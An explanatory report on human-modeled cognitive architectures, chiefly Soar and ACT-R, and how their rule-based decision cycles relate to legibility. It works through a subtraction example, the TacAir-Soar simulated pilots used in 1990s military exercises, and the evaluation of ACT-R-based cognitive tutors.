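# Human-Modeled Cognitive Architectures as a Precedent for Legible AI

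## What are human-modeled cognitive architectures, and how do they reach a decision?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes proposed as the common machinery of a mind. It runs knowledge for particular tasks, roughly as a computer runs software. The architecture stays the same whether the task is arithmetic, stacking blocks or flying a simulated aircraft, and only the knowledge changes. An architecture is human-modeled if its designers want it to reproduce how people think as well as what they achieve. A chess program that wins by searching millions of positions plays well but is a poor model of how people play.

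Researchers have been building human-modeled architectures since the 1970s. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews ten families of cognitive architecture. Two of these, Soar and ACT-R, are the oldest and most widely used, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022). John Laird, of the University of Michigan, has worked on Soar for about forty years, and it has been in use since 1983, according to the project's website. Soar's developers mostly want to build capable artificial agents. ACT-R comes from the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who mostly want detailed models of human behaviour. In both architectures, people write knowledge as rules that other people can read, and a running program can record which rules it used.

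### Rules, a memory and a way of choosing

Soar and ACT-R both descend from the production system, a program made of if-then rules, a working memory, and a procedure for deciding what to do when several rules match. Working memory holds the symbols that describe the current situation and goals. When a rule's conditions match the contents of working memory, the system may carry out the rule's actions. These usually change working memory and so make other rules match. Davis and King trace the idea to a general scheme of computation that the logician Emil Post proposed in 1943 (*The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, based on a 1977 article).

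Schunn and Klahr, in *Stances*, give the example of someone shouting "Fire!" A person reading in a library looks up to find the source of the shout, while a police trainee on a firing range pulls the trigger. Different rules match because the two people have different things in mind when they hear the word. The reader's rules for reading also still match, so there must be a way to choose between reading on and looking up. Researchers call this conflict resolution. Early systems favoured rules that matched the newest items in memory, rules with more conditions, or rules that the programmer had ranked higher. Later systems took account of how well each rule had worked in the past.

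In an ordinary program, procedures call one another in an order the author fixed. In a pure production system, rules don't call each other. Each rule leaves symbols in working memory, and any rule that matches them may run next. Davis and King describe a toy version whose working memory holds only five symbols, so each new symbol pushes out an old one. This limit is inconvenient for an engineer, but a psychologist can treat it as a theory of forgetting.

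The same essay distinguishes two groups of builders. Those who built expert systems, such as the medical diagnosis program MYCIN, wanted only correct answers. The psychologists also wanted errors, because a model of a person should make the same mistakes as the person. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took the psychologists' approach, and in 1972 they claimed that production systems model human problem solving well because something like a production system actually produces it. They acknowledged that nobody could yet make a conclusive case. Davis and King considered it an open question whether resemblance to human thought contributed at all to the success of rule-based programs. Modelers have remained divided. Schunn and Klahr report that some treat the production system as a loose metaphor, but Anderson wrote in 1993 that cognitive skills really do consist of production rules.

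### Newell's complaint, and his remedy

Newell soon made production systems part of a larger argument. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on the papers of a psychology symposium, which he admired individually but doubted added up. He complained that psychologists discover an effect, run many experiments on it, and then try to explain it by settling an either-or question, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel, or one memory or two. He listed 59 such effects and 24 such oppositions, then asked his audience to imagine thirty more years of equally good work, with another hundred effects and another forty oppositions. He didn't think this would produce a science of the mind, because the oppositions never got settled and "matters simply become muddier and muddier."

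Newell thought the problem was that people can do the same task in quite different ways. In an experiment on counting dots, for instance, a subject who knows there are never more than five can stop counting early, which changes the timing the experimenter is trying to explain. Averaging over people who use different methods may produce a smooth curve that describes none of them. Newell thought the theories of the day could not rule out such alternatives because they listed mental operations without the control structure, the programmers' term for the part that determines which operation comes next. Similarly, no one could work out what a given Fortran program does from a list of the programming language's operations.

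He proposed three solutions. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the experimental task, study all of one complex activity, such as chess, or write a single program that performs many different laboratory tasks, given the instructions for each. He knew of no model of human control other than production systems. He compared finding out which control system people have to working out a computer's machine language from the output of its programs. He thought this would be hard but possible with enough varied tasks, because each candidate system implies different timings and memory loads.

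In a well-known experiment, people memorize a few digits, see another digit, and report whether it was in the set. Davis and King recount that Newell's first production system for this task gave the right answers but the wrong reaction times. Refining it led him to a new hypothesis, that certain delays came from decoding the remembered digits rather than searching through them. A running model can suggest hypotheses in this way, though they still need to be confirmed.

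Building a single program for many tasks became Newell's main project. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), a blog post on the paper, traces how this led to Soar, which he worked on until his death in 1992. In his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell called for one architecture to account for the whole range of human thought. He listed thirteen constraints on any such theory, including operating in real time, using language, learning from experience and having a sense of self. As Laird explains, he also sorted mental events in the book by duration: about a millisecond for a neuron, ten for a neural circuit, a hundred for one deliberate act, and a second or more for anything that takes several such acts.

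The programme is appealing because it stops theorists from inventing a new mechanism for every experiment, which would let them fit almost any result. Models of subtraction and chess must use the same memories and decision procedure, so a change that improves one model can break the other.

### How Soar reaches a decision

An operator is Soar's unit of deliberate action, such as moving a block, turning a robot, or adding two numbers. Soar uses several rules for each operator. Laird illustrates this with the task of building a tower of blocks on a particular spot. The following pass through Soar's cycle uses that task, with some details added from his robot examples.

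1. Input. Soar places in working memory whatever its sensors report and anything that it has just retrieved from long-term memory.
2. Elaboration. Rules add conclusions that follow from the situation. One might mark an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than 8 inches away, so that other rules need not deal in distances.
3. Proposal. A rule proposes moving to the table any block that sits on another block and has nothing on top of it. If three blocks fit, the rule fires three times and there are three operators to consider.
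4. Comparison. Further rules add preferences: this operator is better than that one, this one is as good as can be, reject this one. Here a rule rejects moving any block that is already part of the tower.
5. Selection. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure works through the preferences and picks one operator.
6. Application. Rules belonging to the chosen operator change working memory, for example by creating a command to move the block.
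7. Output. Soar sends the command to the motor system, and the cycle starts again.

In Soar, rules for elaboration, proposal and comparison fire in parallel, and their conclusions disappear as soon as their conditions stop holding. For example, a robot's proposal to roll forward disappears when an obstacle comes into range. A rule therefore only contributes to a decision, which Soar makes anew each time from whatever knowledge is relevant at that moment.

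Soar sometimes lacks the knowledge to proceed. It may have no operator to consider, several with no basis for choosing between them, or a chosen operator that no rule can carry out. Each of these is an impasse, and it opens a subproblem with its own state, called a substate, in which Soar runs the same cycle to resolve the impasse. Suppose Soar could move either of two blocks and has no preference between them. In the subproblem, it can simulate moving each one, compare the results with the goal, and return a preference for the better move. The impasse then ends and the substate disappears. The impasse also ends if someone takes away all the blocks but one, because only one proposal remains and Soar selects it. This mechanism handles much of what other designers would build separate modules for, including planning and breaking a large task into smaller ones.

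Soar then learns from the episode through chunking. It traces the result of the subproblem back through the rules that produced it to the facts about the original situation on which those rules depended. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. If the imagined comparison favoured the red block because the tower needed it next, and its colour played no part, the new rule's conditions will include the tower but not the colour. The next time the same conditions hold, the rule produces the preference at once and no impasse arises. Laird describes the current version of chunking as producing rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the subproblem, so a rule preserves any mistake in that reasoning.

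### How ACT-R reaches a decision

ACT-R divides the mind into modules for functions such as vision, movement, goals and memory for facts. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, associates these modules with distinct regions of the cortex. Each module communicates with the rules through a buffer, which can hold only one item at a time, according to the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial*. (ACT-R's users call this item a chunk, a term unrelated to Soar's chunking. This report calls it a fact.) Rules can test only what is in the buffers, so ACT-R must fetch any other knowledge into a buffer before a rule can test it.

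For example, an ACT-R model might simulate a pupil working out 52 − 38 on paper who has just borrowed and now has 12 over 8 in the units column. The goal buffer holds the column. ACT-R selects one of the rules that match, and that rule requests a fact about 12 minus 8. Declarative memory, the store of long-term facts, finds the best match and puts "12 − 8 = 4" into the retrieval buffer. Another rule now matches and writes the 4. If the retrieval fails, the buffer shows the failure, and a rule for counting down might take over.

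Only one rule fires per cycle, and each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of human time. Retrieving a fact takes additional time, which depends on the fact's activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the model has used it. Adding these durations gives a predicted response time that experimenters can compare with measured human response times, which is more or less what Newell had asked for.

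ACT-R learns new rules by merging pairs that fire one after the other. For example, it can merge the rule that requests an answer from memory with the rule that writes it, making a single rule that writes 4 whenever a column has 12 over 8, without retrieving anything. The merged rule starts with a low utility, a number ACT-R uses to choose between competing rules, so ACT-R has to create it many times before it displaces the original pair.

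### What they share and where they part

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) is the most detailed comparison of the two architectures. Laird, a Soar developer, treats both evenly and was struck most by their similarity. Each has a fixed set of memories, symbols in working memory, and a cycle that selects one deliberate act at a time, at roughly 50 milliseconds per act when the aim is to model people. Each also attaches numbers to its symbols and rules. The agent's own rules cannot read these numbers or change them directly, and Laird describes a "wall" between the two kinds of information.

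He considers working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between ACT-R and Soar. ACT-R has few buffers, so a model must keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and fetching them back. Soar does not limit what working memory can hold, which makes complex agents easier to write but also makes Soar less likely to reproduce the ways people run out of short-term memory. In practice, many modelers loosen ACT-R's limit by adding buffers for a particular task, such as one for intermediate results in language processing. This seems to be a reason for some caution among those who value ACT-R for its constraints.

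The deliberate act is also different in the two architectures: in ACT-R it is the firing of a single rule, while in Soar it is an operator, which many rules may help to propose, judge and apply. Because those jobs are separate, Soar can detect which of them has failed. ACT-R has no equivalent of the impasse, and Laird finds planning and reasoning about one's own reasoning harder to achieve in it. Soar is at a disadvantage, however, in modeling how people learn skills, because a new rule is available at once. To match human skill acquisition closely, Laird's group had to alter Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

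### Three ways to be legible

People often call systems of this kind transparent, but the word covers three properties, and a system can have some without the others. A system has readable parts if a person can read one rule or fact and say what it does. It has traceable decisions if a person can work out afterwards which knowledge produced a given action. It has foreseeable behaviour if a person can predict what the whole system will do in a new situation. "Legible" here covers all three, and it matters each time which one is meant.

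A production system for column subtraction shows how they separate. It works from right to left and has three rules:

- Write: if the top digit is at least as large as the bottom digit, write the difference and move one column left.
- Borrow: if the top digit is smaller than the bottom digit, add ten to it, and take one from the nearest top digit to the left that is not 0.
- Stop: if no column remains, stop.

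Anyone who has been to school can read these rules. On 52 − 38, they fire in the order Borrow, Write, Write, Stop, and the answer is 14. The program correctly solves every problem whose top number is larger than the bottom one and contains no zero. The next example, 304 − 147, has a zero in its top number.

| Cycle | Column | Rule that fires | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 over 7 | Borrow | 4 becomes 14, and the 3 in the hundreds becomes 2 |
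| 2 | 14 over 7 | Write | 7 goes into the answer |
| 3 | 0 over 4 | Borrow | 0 becomes 10, and the 2 becomes 1 |
| 4 | 10 over 4 | Write | 6 goes into the answer |
| 5 | 1 over 1 | Write | 0 goes into the answer |
| 6 | none left | Stop | the answer stands at 067 |

The right answer is 157. The trace is complete, and it leads straight to the fault: in the first cycle the program took away a hundred and gave back ten. On 100 − 37 the same program does something else again. It writes one digit and gets stuck, because there is nothing left to borrow from. (In Soar this would be an impasse.)

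The fix is to let Borrow take one from the very next digit, even if that digit is 0. The 0 in 304 then becomes −1, which looks like a mistake, but in the next column Borrow adds ten to make 9, and the answer comes out right. A person judging the rules one at a time could easily choose the faulty version because it reads more sensibly than the correct one.

A patient reader could still have foreseen all this by thinking to ask about zeros and working through a case. Clear rules and the promise of a trace don't remove the need for that work. It takes a minute with three rules, but TacAir-Soar, a simulated combat pilot, has more than 8,000.

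Davis and King pointed out in 1977 that the property that makes individual rules readable also makes the behaviour of the whole program hard to follow. Each rule stands on its own because no other rule calls it, but for the same reason the program's text doesn't show the order in which the rules will run. The overall behaviour "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules", even in simple tasks. Their example is a production system that uses five rules to add two single-digit numbers. An ordinary procedure for the same job takes five short lines, and a reader can follow the steps from top to bottom. In the production system, one rule has to check that a certain quantity has a value and that another has never come up, just to ensure that a first step happens only once. Davis and King concluded that production systems are in general less transparent than equivalent ordinary programs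 when the behaviour of the whole is what matters.

The small addition program also learns, which makes its behavior harder to predict. After working out 4 + 2, it has seven more rules, and the next time it gives the answer in one step. Schunn and Klahr report that when modelers in the 1980s turned on learning in larger programs that had run well without it, some of them stopped working altogether. Learning can also make the trace less informative. Once Soar has stored the result of a subproblem as a rule, the trace of a later decision shows that rule firing but not the comparison that originally justified it. The reasons can then be recovered only if someone kept the earlier trace.

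The first two kinds of legibility are still useful. The first line of the trace showed the subtraction error, and changing a few words in one rule fixed it. Most people who maintain software would welcome that help. But it comes after the error, and someone deciding whether to trust a system with a new task needs some help beforehand.

Today, the most important comparison is with end-to-end learned systems, which learn from data how to get from input to output. They have no hand-written rules to read, so people find out what they will do largely by trying them. Soar and ACT-R were designed to have readable parts and traceable decisions, and people have used them for decades. Their history bears on whether a machine that reasons in humanlike, inspectable steps can match one trained end to end, and whether the people in charge of it could better predict what it will do.

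## Could a rule-based simulated pilot do its job in military exercises?

TacAir-Soar flew simulated American warplanes in large military exercises in the 1990s, well enough that the Air Force and the Navy later used it for training. Its job was easier than a real pilot's, because the simulator supplied its view of the world as numbers and symbols and handled the physical flying. Researchers at the University of Michigan, the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon University began the project in 1992 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Several of them later joined Soar Technology, a company set up to bring the software into service.

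### What the exercises needed

DARPA wanted networked battles with about 50,000 simulated vehicles, aircraft and soldiers, but could afford only about a thousand human participants, so programs had to control the rest. Existing programs, called semi-automated forces, could drive from point to point in formation but could not take up a defensive position on a hill, which requires some idea of where the enemy might come from and how to hide. A human controller had to take over for such tasks, and training one took about six months.

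Trainees also quickly recognised these automated aircraft and exploited their known weaknesses, according to Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993) in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators*. They aimed to build a simulated pilot that nobody in the exercise could tell from a human one.

A simulated pilot that reacted instantly, or read the simulator's own records of who was where, would shoot down more trainees but teach them less. TacAir-Soar therefore received roughly the information a cockpit would show a human pilot, and its aircraft could not turn harder than a human body can stand. Where it still responded too quickly, the developers added delays. They admitted that these were ad hoc fixes and that a proper model of the body would have been better.

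### Writing down what pilots know

Jones and colleagues wrote the first rules after studying air tactics and interviewing former pilots and radar intercept officers, the crew members who run a fighter's radar. They began with a standard training problem, intercepting an unarmed aircraft that flies straight and level. The fighter fires a long-range missile, then a medium-range one, then a short-range one from behind, and at each stage it prepares for a miss. Meanwhile it keeps some distance to the side of the target's flight path. Pilots call this distance lateral separation.

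The developers wanted the program to contain the reason for moving the fighter to the right distance at the right moment, as well as the instruction to do it. The fighter needs room to swing round behind the target if its earlier missiles miss. With that reason in the program, a fighter that lost its chance at a medium-range shot could get back on course for the short-range one, although nobody had written a rule for that mishap. The developers also grouped the rules by subject, so that a new radar would mainly require changes to the radar rules.

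This was a sensible design, but in 1993 there was little evidence for it beyond the easy case. The program could only partly handle the next problem, an opponent that manoeuvres and shoots back. By early 1995, after about two years of work, the program had about 1,700 rules and 200 operators, and it eventually grew to 8,000 or more rules.

Much of what the rules needed was not in any manual. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997) describes how the developers maintained RWA-Soar, the helicopter version. Military experts watched it in an exercise about every two months and wrote critiques, and the developers changed the rules in response. Official doctrine changed slowly and gave little trouble, but sometimes two experts disagreed on a fine point of tactics, and the developers had to settle something that nobody had written down. The developers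 also kept finding gaps in what they called common sense, such as how to reason about space, terrain and teamwork. Changing the rules required detailed knowledge of both Soar and the program's goal structure, so a military expert without that knowledge could not fix the behaviour they criticised.

### One intercept, step by step

Suppose two F-14 fighters are guarding an airfield and two MiG-29s are coming to clear them away. TacAir-Soar flies all four. The lead F-14 starts with briefing instructions to intercept enemy aircraft that approach the airfield, leave others alone, and identify a target before firing.

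The F-14s have longer-range radar, so they detect the MiGs first. Rules classify the contacts as hostile and heading for the airfield, and propose an intercept. No rule can carry out a whole intercept, so Soar reaches an impasse and selects a smaller operator, repeating this until it reaches something the aircraft can do at once.

| Operator | Why it is not finished |
|---|---|
| Execute the mission | The patrol period is not over |
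| Intercept | The MiGs are still coming |
| Use a missile | The F-14 is not in a position to fire |
| Reach a firing position | It is too close to the MiG's line of flight |
| Gain lateral separation | It is on the wrong heading |
| Turn | Nothing prevents this, so the F-14 turns |

The stack runs from the top down, but rules at every level keep matching the latest information. Once the F-14 is about 10 kilometres to the side, an operator for keeping the separation replaces the one for gaining it, and the turn below disappears. The four operators above stay the same. If the MiG turns, the separation changes and the F-14 turns too. Because the opponent's first turn would spoil an exact path, the program commits only to something general, such as passing on the MiG's right, and it can drop that too.

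The leader targets the nearer MiG, assigns the farther one to its wingman, and fires. It then turns partly away, which slows the approach while its radar keeps guiding the missile. The MiG's radar can't detect a missile, but its simulated pilot has rules for recognising the manoeuvre as one that usually follows a launch, so it reacts as if a missile were on its way and turns at right angles to the F-14. The F-14's radar relies on movement towards or away from it, so it loses the MiG, and the missile loses its guidance. The F-14's simulated pilot uses its own rules to infer from the MiG's turn that the missile has probably failed, and brings the aircraft round for another attack.

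Soar was less suited to handling separate tasks at once. A pilot has to fly an intercept and also interpret the opponent's manoeuvres, but Soar allows only one stack of goals at a time. The developers worked around this by putting the interpretation at the bottom of the stack, beneath the turn. Any change higher in the stack erased the interpretation, so they usually limited it to a single decision. The workaround also made the record a little misleading, because the stack listed the interpretation as part of making a turn.

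### Forty-eight hours over a simulated theatre of war

TacAir-Soar's first operational exercise, in November 1994, involved about 2,000 simulated and real vehicles at 19 sites in the United States and Europe. TacAir-Soar shot down human pilots in simulators more than once. It lost some of its aircraft to missile batteries that its developers hadn't known about.

The main test was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, an operational training exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft. By the developers' count, it successfully flew more than 95 percent of its 722 assigned sorties. That figure is not a win rate. The developers had argued beforehand that a simulated pilot could fail its mission tactically and still do everything an exercise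 required, provided it followed its orders and behaved like a person. They said the system was new mainly in its scale and in combining so many abilities in one program.

RWA-Soar took part in the tests leading up to the exercise. It simulated a company of eight attack helicopters and its commander. A human battalion commander sent written orders in a standard military format. The simulated commander planned a route that stayed behind cover, sent the plan back for approval, and then briefed the pilots. In December 1996 it ran three companies at once, so one person could direct 18 to 24 helicopters by writing orders to their commanders.

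Simulated pilots that flew well individually did not automatically work well as a team. Hill and colleagues compare the problem to road traffic, where drivers coordinate without sharing a goal. A helicopter might crash, run out of ammunition or drop off the network, and no list of prepared responses would cover every case. The researchers therefore used 251 general rules about shared goals, covering when the team has committed to a goal, when a member should tell the others something, and when radio silence matters more. They reused these rules for Marine transport helicopters and were adapting them for simulated soccer, which is good evidence that people can reuse readable rules across jobs.

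However, the developers ran the helicopter software themselves, so the tests showed what it could do with them present. It generally handled orders that outside experts had written only hours or days before, but the developers sometimes had to adjust its knowledge to fit a new situation.

### Flying with trainees

In July 1998, TacAir-Soar took part in RoadRunner 98, an exercise at the Air Force's training laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, that prepared fighter crews for deployment. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that it flew over 200 sorties in five days. For the first time, it flew on the same side as people in simulators and close to them. Its main jobs were to attack air defences and bomb enemy airfields while other aircraft protected it.

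During the first two days, TacAir-Soar scored more air-to-air kills than the trainees did. This reflected well on the software but was bad for the exercise, because when the escorts failed to keep enemy fighters away, the simulated bombers had to fight their way through instead of bombing. If the aircraft sent to attack the air defences never got there, ground fire would probably destroy the bombers behind them, and the airfield would stay open and launch more fighters. By the third day the trainees had about as many kills as the software, and by the end of the week the simulated aircraft almost always reached their targets. The software was probably most useful here because it depended on the trainees, as human colleagues would have.

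Nielsen and his co-authors also cite an incident as evidence that people found the software hard to tell from a human pilot. One pilot lost his flight leader in the confusion, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake, and flew with it for some distance before a controller corrected him. This is a weak test of the software's reasoning, because he saw only the image of an aircraft from outside, and holding a steady course is one of the easier parts of a pilot's job. The laboratory's detailed graphics also showed jerky flight corrections that casual observers had missed.

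Coyote 98, a demonstration at the same laboratory later that year, paired a human leader with a simulated wingman that took spoken orders. One leader used the wrong vocabulary, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it acknowledged him, asked for a coded authentication, and stayed on its existing heading. Once he gave the right code, it obeyed and rejoined him. The wingman had acted correctly, because procedure required pilots to verify orders from unknown sources. Its behaviour was easy to explain afterwards, but the people present found it funny, which suggests they hadn't expected it.

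### Asking the pilot why

Military users needed a way to check that the software followed doctrine. The developers linked its rules to the manuals, documents and interviews behind them, so a reviewer could trace a rule back to its justification. Reviewers could also inspect a simulated pilot's decisions while it flew, and experts judged its behaviour.

The experts at Mesa found this insufficient. They could see the data going into a decision, but they wanted a better understanding than the raw inputs allowed. The developers responded with the Situational Awareness Panel, which graphically displayed the simulated pilot's interpretation of the situation and the decision that followed. Presumably, the bearing and speed of a radar contact meant little to an observer who couldn't tell whether the program had classified it as a threat.

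In 1994, W. Lewis Johnson described Debrief, which he had built into TacAir-Soar so that simulated pilots could answer questions after a mission. Human pilots do this in a debriefing, where an instructor asks what they did and why. The questioner chose a question from a menu, and Debrief answered in English sentences and diagrams.

Debrief explained a decision by recalling the situation and making the decision again, first with the original details and then with some of them changed. It couldn't look up the rule responsible because a Soar program has no access to its own rules. If the fighter's choice of missile changed when the target was closer but not when it was higher, for example, the explanation would include distance but not altitude. Debrief could also report what the pilot would have done in the altered situation. It stored what it learned through chunking, which made later explanations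 easier.

This kind of explanation is stronger than a plausible story told afterwards because the answers come from rerunning the pilot's own decision-making. It still depends on an accurate memory of the situation. It also doesn't show that the decision was good; a reviewer would need the links to doctrine to judge that. None of these tools was designed to predict what the program would do in a new situation. The developers had to observe it in exercises to find out.

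Michael van Lent, who had also worked on the simulated pilots, took up the same problem in Full Spectrum Command, a training game for the Army. In 2004 he, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso described how, after a mission, players could question the simulated soldiers about their actions. They called this an explainable artificial intelligence system, and later writers usually trace the term "explainable AI" to their paper.

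### What the rules did not have to do

TacAir-Soar did not need vision because it received information as data, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet, which a human pilot would have to read from a dial. It sent back about two dozen kinds of command, such as a desired heading or speed, and the simulator calculated how the aircraft would move. The exercises did not test whether the program could recognise a distant shape through a canopy or handle an aircraft near its limits, which are large parts of a pilot's skill.

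To save time, the developers also moved some calculations out of the rules and into ordinary C code. The rules had originally calculated the angles and distances between aircraft, and had to recalculate them almost every time the program made a decision. The C code instead supplied these figures as if they were instrument readings. The developers pointed out that designers of real fighters also give such work to the instruments to spare the pilot. This is reasonable, but someone reading only the rules would no longer see how the program arrived at the figures.

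The pilots also didn't improve with practice. Soar's learning mechanism helped with memory and explanation, but people supplied the tactics, and RWA-Soar didn't use learning at all. The rules therefore stayed as written unless people improved them. Evaluation also relied largely on experts, who watched the software fly and commented on it. Their comments can expose errors in tactics but don't measure how often people mistake the software for a human pilot.

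Speech was limited to set phrases. *Communication with Intelligent Agents*, by Nielsen, Koss and colleagues, describes more than 200 message templates, each with fixed wording and gaps for details such as a call sign or a radio frequency. Military radio talk is already so regular that a new pilot could lead the simulated wingman into combat after five minutes' training in the vocabulary by one account, or ten by another. But the program couldn't understand a paraphrase unless someone had written a template for it. If a speaker paused in the middle of a long order, the speech recogniser might treat the pause as the end and reject the part already spoken. The replies sounded like a computer, which some users found useful in training because they could tell which pilots were human.

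In 1999 the Navy built TacAir-Soar into a system for training air controllers aboard the amphibious assault ship Bonhomme Richard. The system avoided the speech problem by having the trainee speak to a human instructor, who chose the matching phrase from a menu and sent it to the simulated aircraft. By 2000, TacAir-Soar had also provided air support in the Navy's fleet experiments and taken part in joint training. Those accounts end in 2000, so they don't show how long the services kept using it.

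## Did tutoring software built on a model of students' reasoning work?

Cognitive tutors are teaching programs that contain a production system able to solve each exercise in the ways a student reasonably might. They helped students learn in some settings but not others, and in the largest trial they raised test scores only in the second year. John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon began building them in 1983, mainly to test ACT, the theory of learning that became ACT-R. If a skill consists largely of production rules, a program containing those rules should be able to follow a student's reasoning and step in when the reasoning goes wrong.

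In *Cognitive Tutors* (1995), Anderson, Corbett and colleagues review ten years of this work in geometry, algebra and LISP programming. They thought students could learn a fact, such as a theorem, by reading or hearing it, but could learn the rules for using it only by solving problems. They therefore designed the tutors to supervise practice, and left most of the explaining to textbooks and teachers.

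### One step of algebra

The group called its method model tracing. After each step a student takes, the tutor searches its model for a rule that would have produced the same step. For the equation 3(x + 4) = 27, the model might contain two correct rules and one that reproduces a common mistake.

| Rule that matches | Student's next line | What the tutor does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: divide both sides by the number outside the brackets | x + 4 = 9 | Accepts the line without comment |
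| Correct: multiply every term in the brackets | 3x + 12 = 27 | Accepts the line without comment |
| Error: multiply only the first term in the brackets | 3x + 4 = 27 | Displays "The 3 multiplies the 4 as well as the x" |
| None | 3x + 11 = 27 | Marks the line as wrong |

The message in the third row comes from a template attached to the error rule, filled in with the numbers from this exercise. In the last row, the student probably multiplied 3 by 4 incorrectly, but this model has no rule for that mistake, so it cannot explain the answer.

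A student who is stuck can ask for a hint. The tutor finds a correct rule that could fire next and displays the text attached to it. Here the first hint might be "How could you get rid of the 3?" and the last, after further requests, "Divide both sides by 3." Some students found the vague early hints annoying and stopped asking. Others kept asking until the tutor gave them the answer, so the developers tied progress through the course to solving problems without help.

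Matching steps to rules is harder when several rules could explain the same step. When a LISP program needed two variables and a student began to create one, the tutor showed a menu so the student could indicate which one they meant. The early tutors also made students correct each mistake before going on, which limited the number of possible interpretations. Later versions were less strict. If a student finished a LISP program that the model could not have produced, the tutor ran it on test cases and accepted it if it worked. Only about 5 percent of such programs worked, so the model seldom missed a correct solution.

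The tutor modeled students' reasoning only in a limited sense. An error rule reproduces a wrong step and includes an explanation of why it is wrong, but Anderson and colleagues generally did not try to diagnose why a student had made it. They also did not model how students read a problem. The tutor started from a coded version of what a student should have understood, and the developers admitted that it was hard to keep part of the solution out of that version.

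### Estimating what a student knows

Model tracing follows a student through one exercise. To decide when the student has practised enough, the LISP tutor also kept a running estimate, for each rule, of the probability that the student had learned it. This is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, set out its four parameters, which here have made-up values:

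- Prior (0.30): the probability that the student knows the rule before the first exercise.
- Slip (0.10): the probability of a wrong answer from a student who knows the rule.
- Guess (0.20): the probability of a right answer from a student who doesn't.
- Learning (0.15): the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it from one exercise.

Let p be the current estimate, s the slip, g the guess and t the learning parameter. After a right answer, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate:

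p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

With these values, students who know the rule and answer correctly account for 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 of all cases. Students who don't know it and guess correctly account for 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The probability that this student already knew the rule is therefore 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The student may also have learned the rule from doing the exercise, so the tutor adds t times the probability that the student didn't already know it, which gives 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15 = 0.71.

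After a wrong answer, the formula is ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)], followed by the same allowance for learning. If the student gets the second exercise wrong, the estimate falls from 0.71 to 0.35. A right answer instead raises it to 0.93, and a third right answer raises it to 0.99. A tutor with a threshold of 0.95 would then treat the rule as mastered. The student moves to the next section after mastering all the rules in the current one.

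A teacher can question any of these numbers. For instance, a guess parameter of 0.20 is clearly too low if the exercise offers only two possible answers. The assumptions behind the numbers are also easy to see, though rather crude. In the model, a student either knows a rule or doesn't, never forgets a rule once learned, and learns each rule independently of the others. The tutor's estimate of the student is therefore simpler than ACT, the theory behind the tutor, in which rules gain strength gradually through practice.

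### Do students learn one rule at a time?

A LISP exercise mixes rules that a student has used many times with new ones, so the time taken on successive exercises would vary erratically even if the student was learning steadily. Anderson and colleagues therefore sorted the data by rule and counted how often each student had already used each one. They found that times and errors fell in regular learning curves as practice on a rule increased. Students started at a better level on rules from earlier lessons than on new ones, and had forgotten only a little between lessons.

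The group also separated the effect of practicing a rule from the effect of practicing a piece of code. In LISP, a programmer may type the same word for different purposes, and the model has a different rule for each purpose. The number of times students had used a rule explained their improvement better than the number of times they had typed the word. The group found a similar pattern in geometry, where several rules may draw on the same theorem. The estimates from knowledge tracing also accurately predicted which problems students would solve in a later test.

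This is good evidence that students learn these subjects in small pieces, about the size of the rules, but weaker evidence about what happens in a student's head. An average curve can fall smoothly whether every student improves gradually, as ACT proposes, or each student suddenly grasps the rule at a different moment, as knowledge tracing assumes. Newell warned psychologists about such averages in 1973.

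### The early evaluations

The LISP tutor produced the best results. In a short course in 1984, students who used it finished the same exercises 30 percent faster than students using an ordinary LISP system, and scored 43 percent higher on a test. A later laboratory study compared the tutor with a version that could only indicate whether a finished program was correct. Students with the full tutor took about a third as long as the others and averaged 55 percent on tests afterwards, compared with 43 percent. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a well-designed tutor could bring students to at least the same proficiency in a third of the time.

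That was their best case. The learners in the 1984 course were university students, and the developers chose the text and the exercises. The comparison group also failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, and the developers thought this fully explained its lower scores.

In the same study, two other versions of the tutor gave help less readily. One marked errors but explained them only if the student asked, and the other gave no help until the student asked. Students using these versions took longer but did just as well on the tests, averaging 55 and 58 percent. An earlier version of ACT had implied that students should correct errors immediately, but ACT-R did not.

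The explanations also helped less than one might expect. In another experiment with the LISP tutor, students who received them made fewer errors while working than students whose tutor only pointed out errors (15 percent against 22 percent), and were more likely to fix an error at the first attempt. But they scored 76 percent on the final exam, while the other group scored 80 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In geometry, Jean McKendree found a lasting benefit only after she rewrote the messages to address students' particular misunderstandings. It seems that the model was useful largely because it found errors quickly, and that a readable rule did not automatically produce a useful explanation.

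Results in schools were more mixed. In 1986–87, students who each had a computer running the geometry tutor scored 14 points higher, on an 80-point scale, than similar students without it. Students who shared a computer gained 4 points, which was not statistically significant. A newer geometry tutor helped only the students of a teacher who had worked closely with the project. They solved just over five proofs out of eight, while students with another teacher solved just over three, with or without the tutor.

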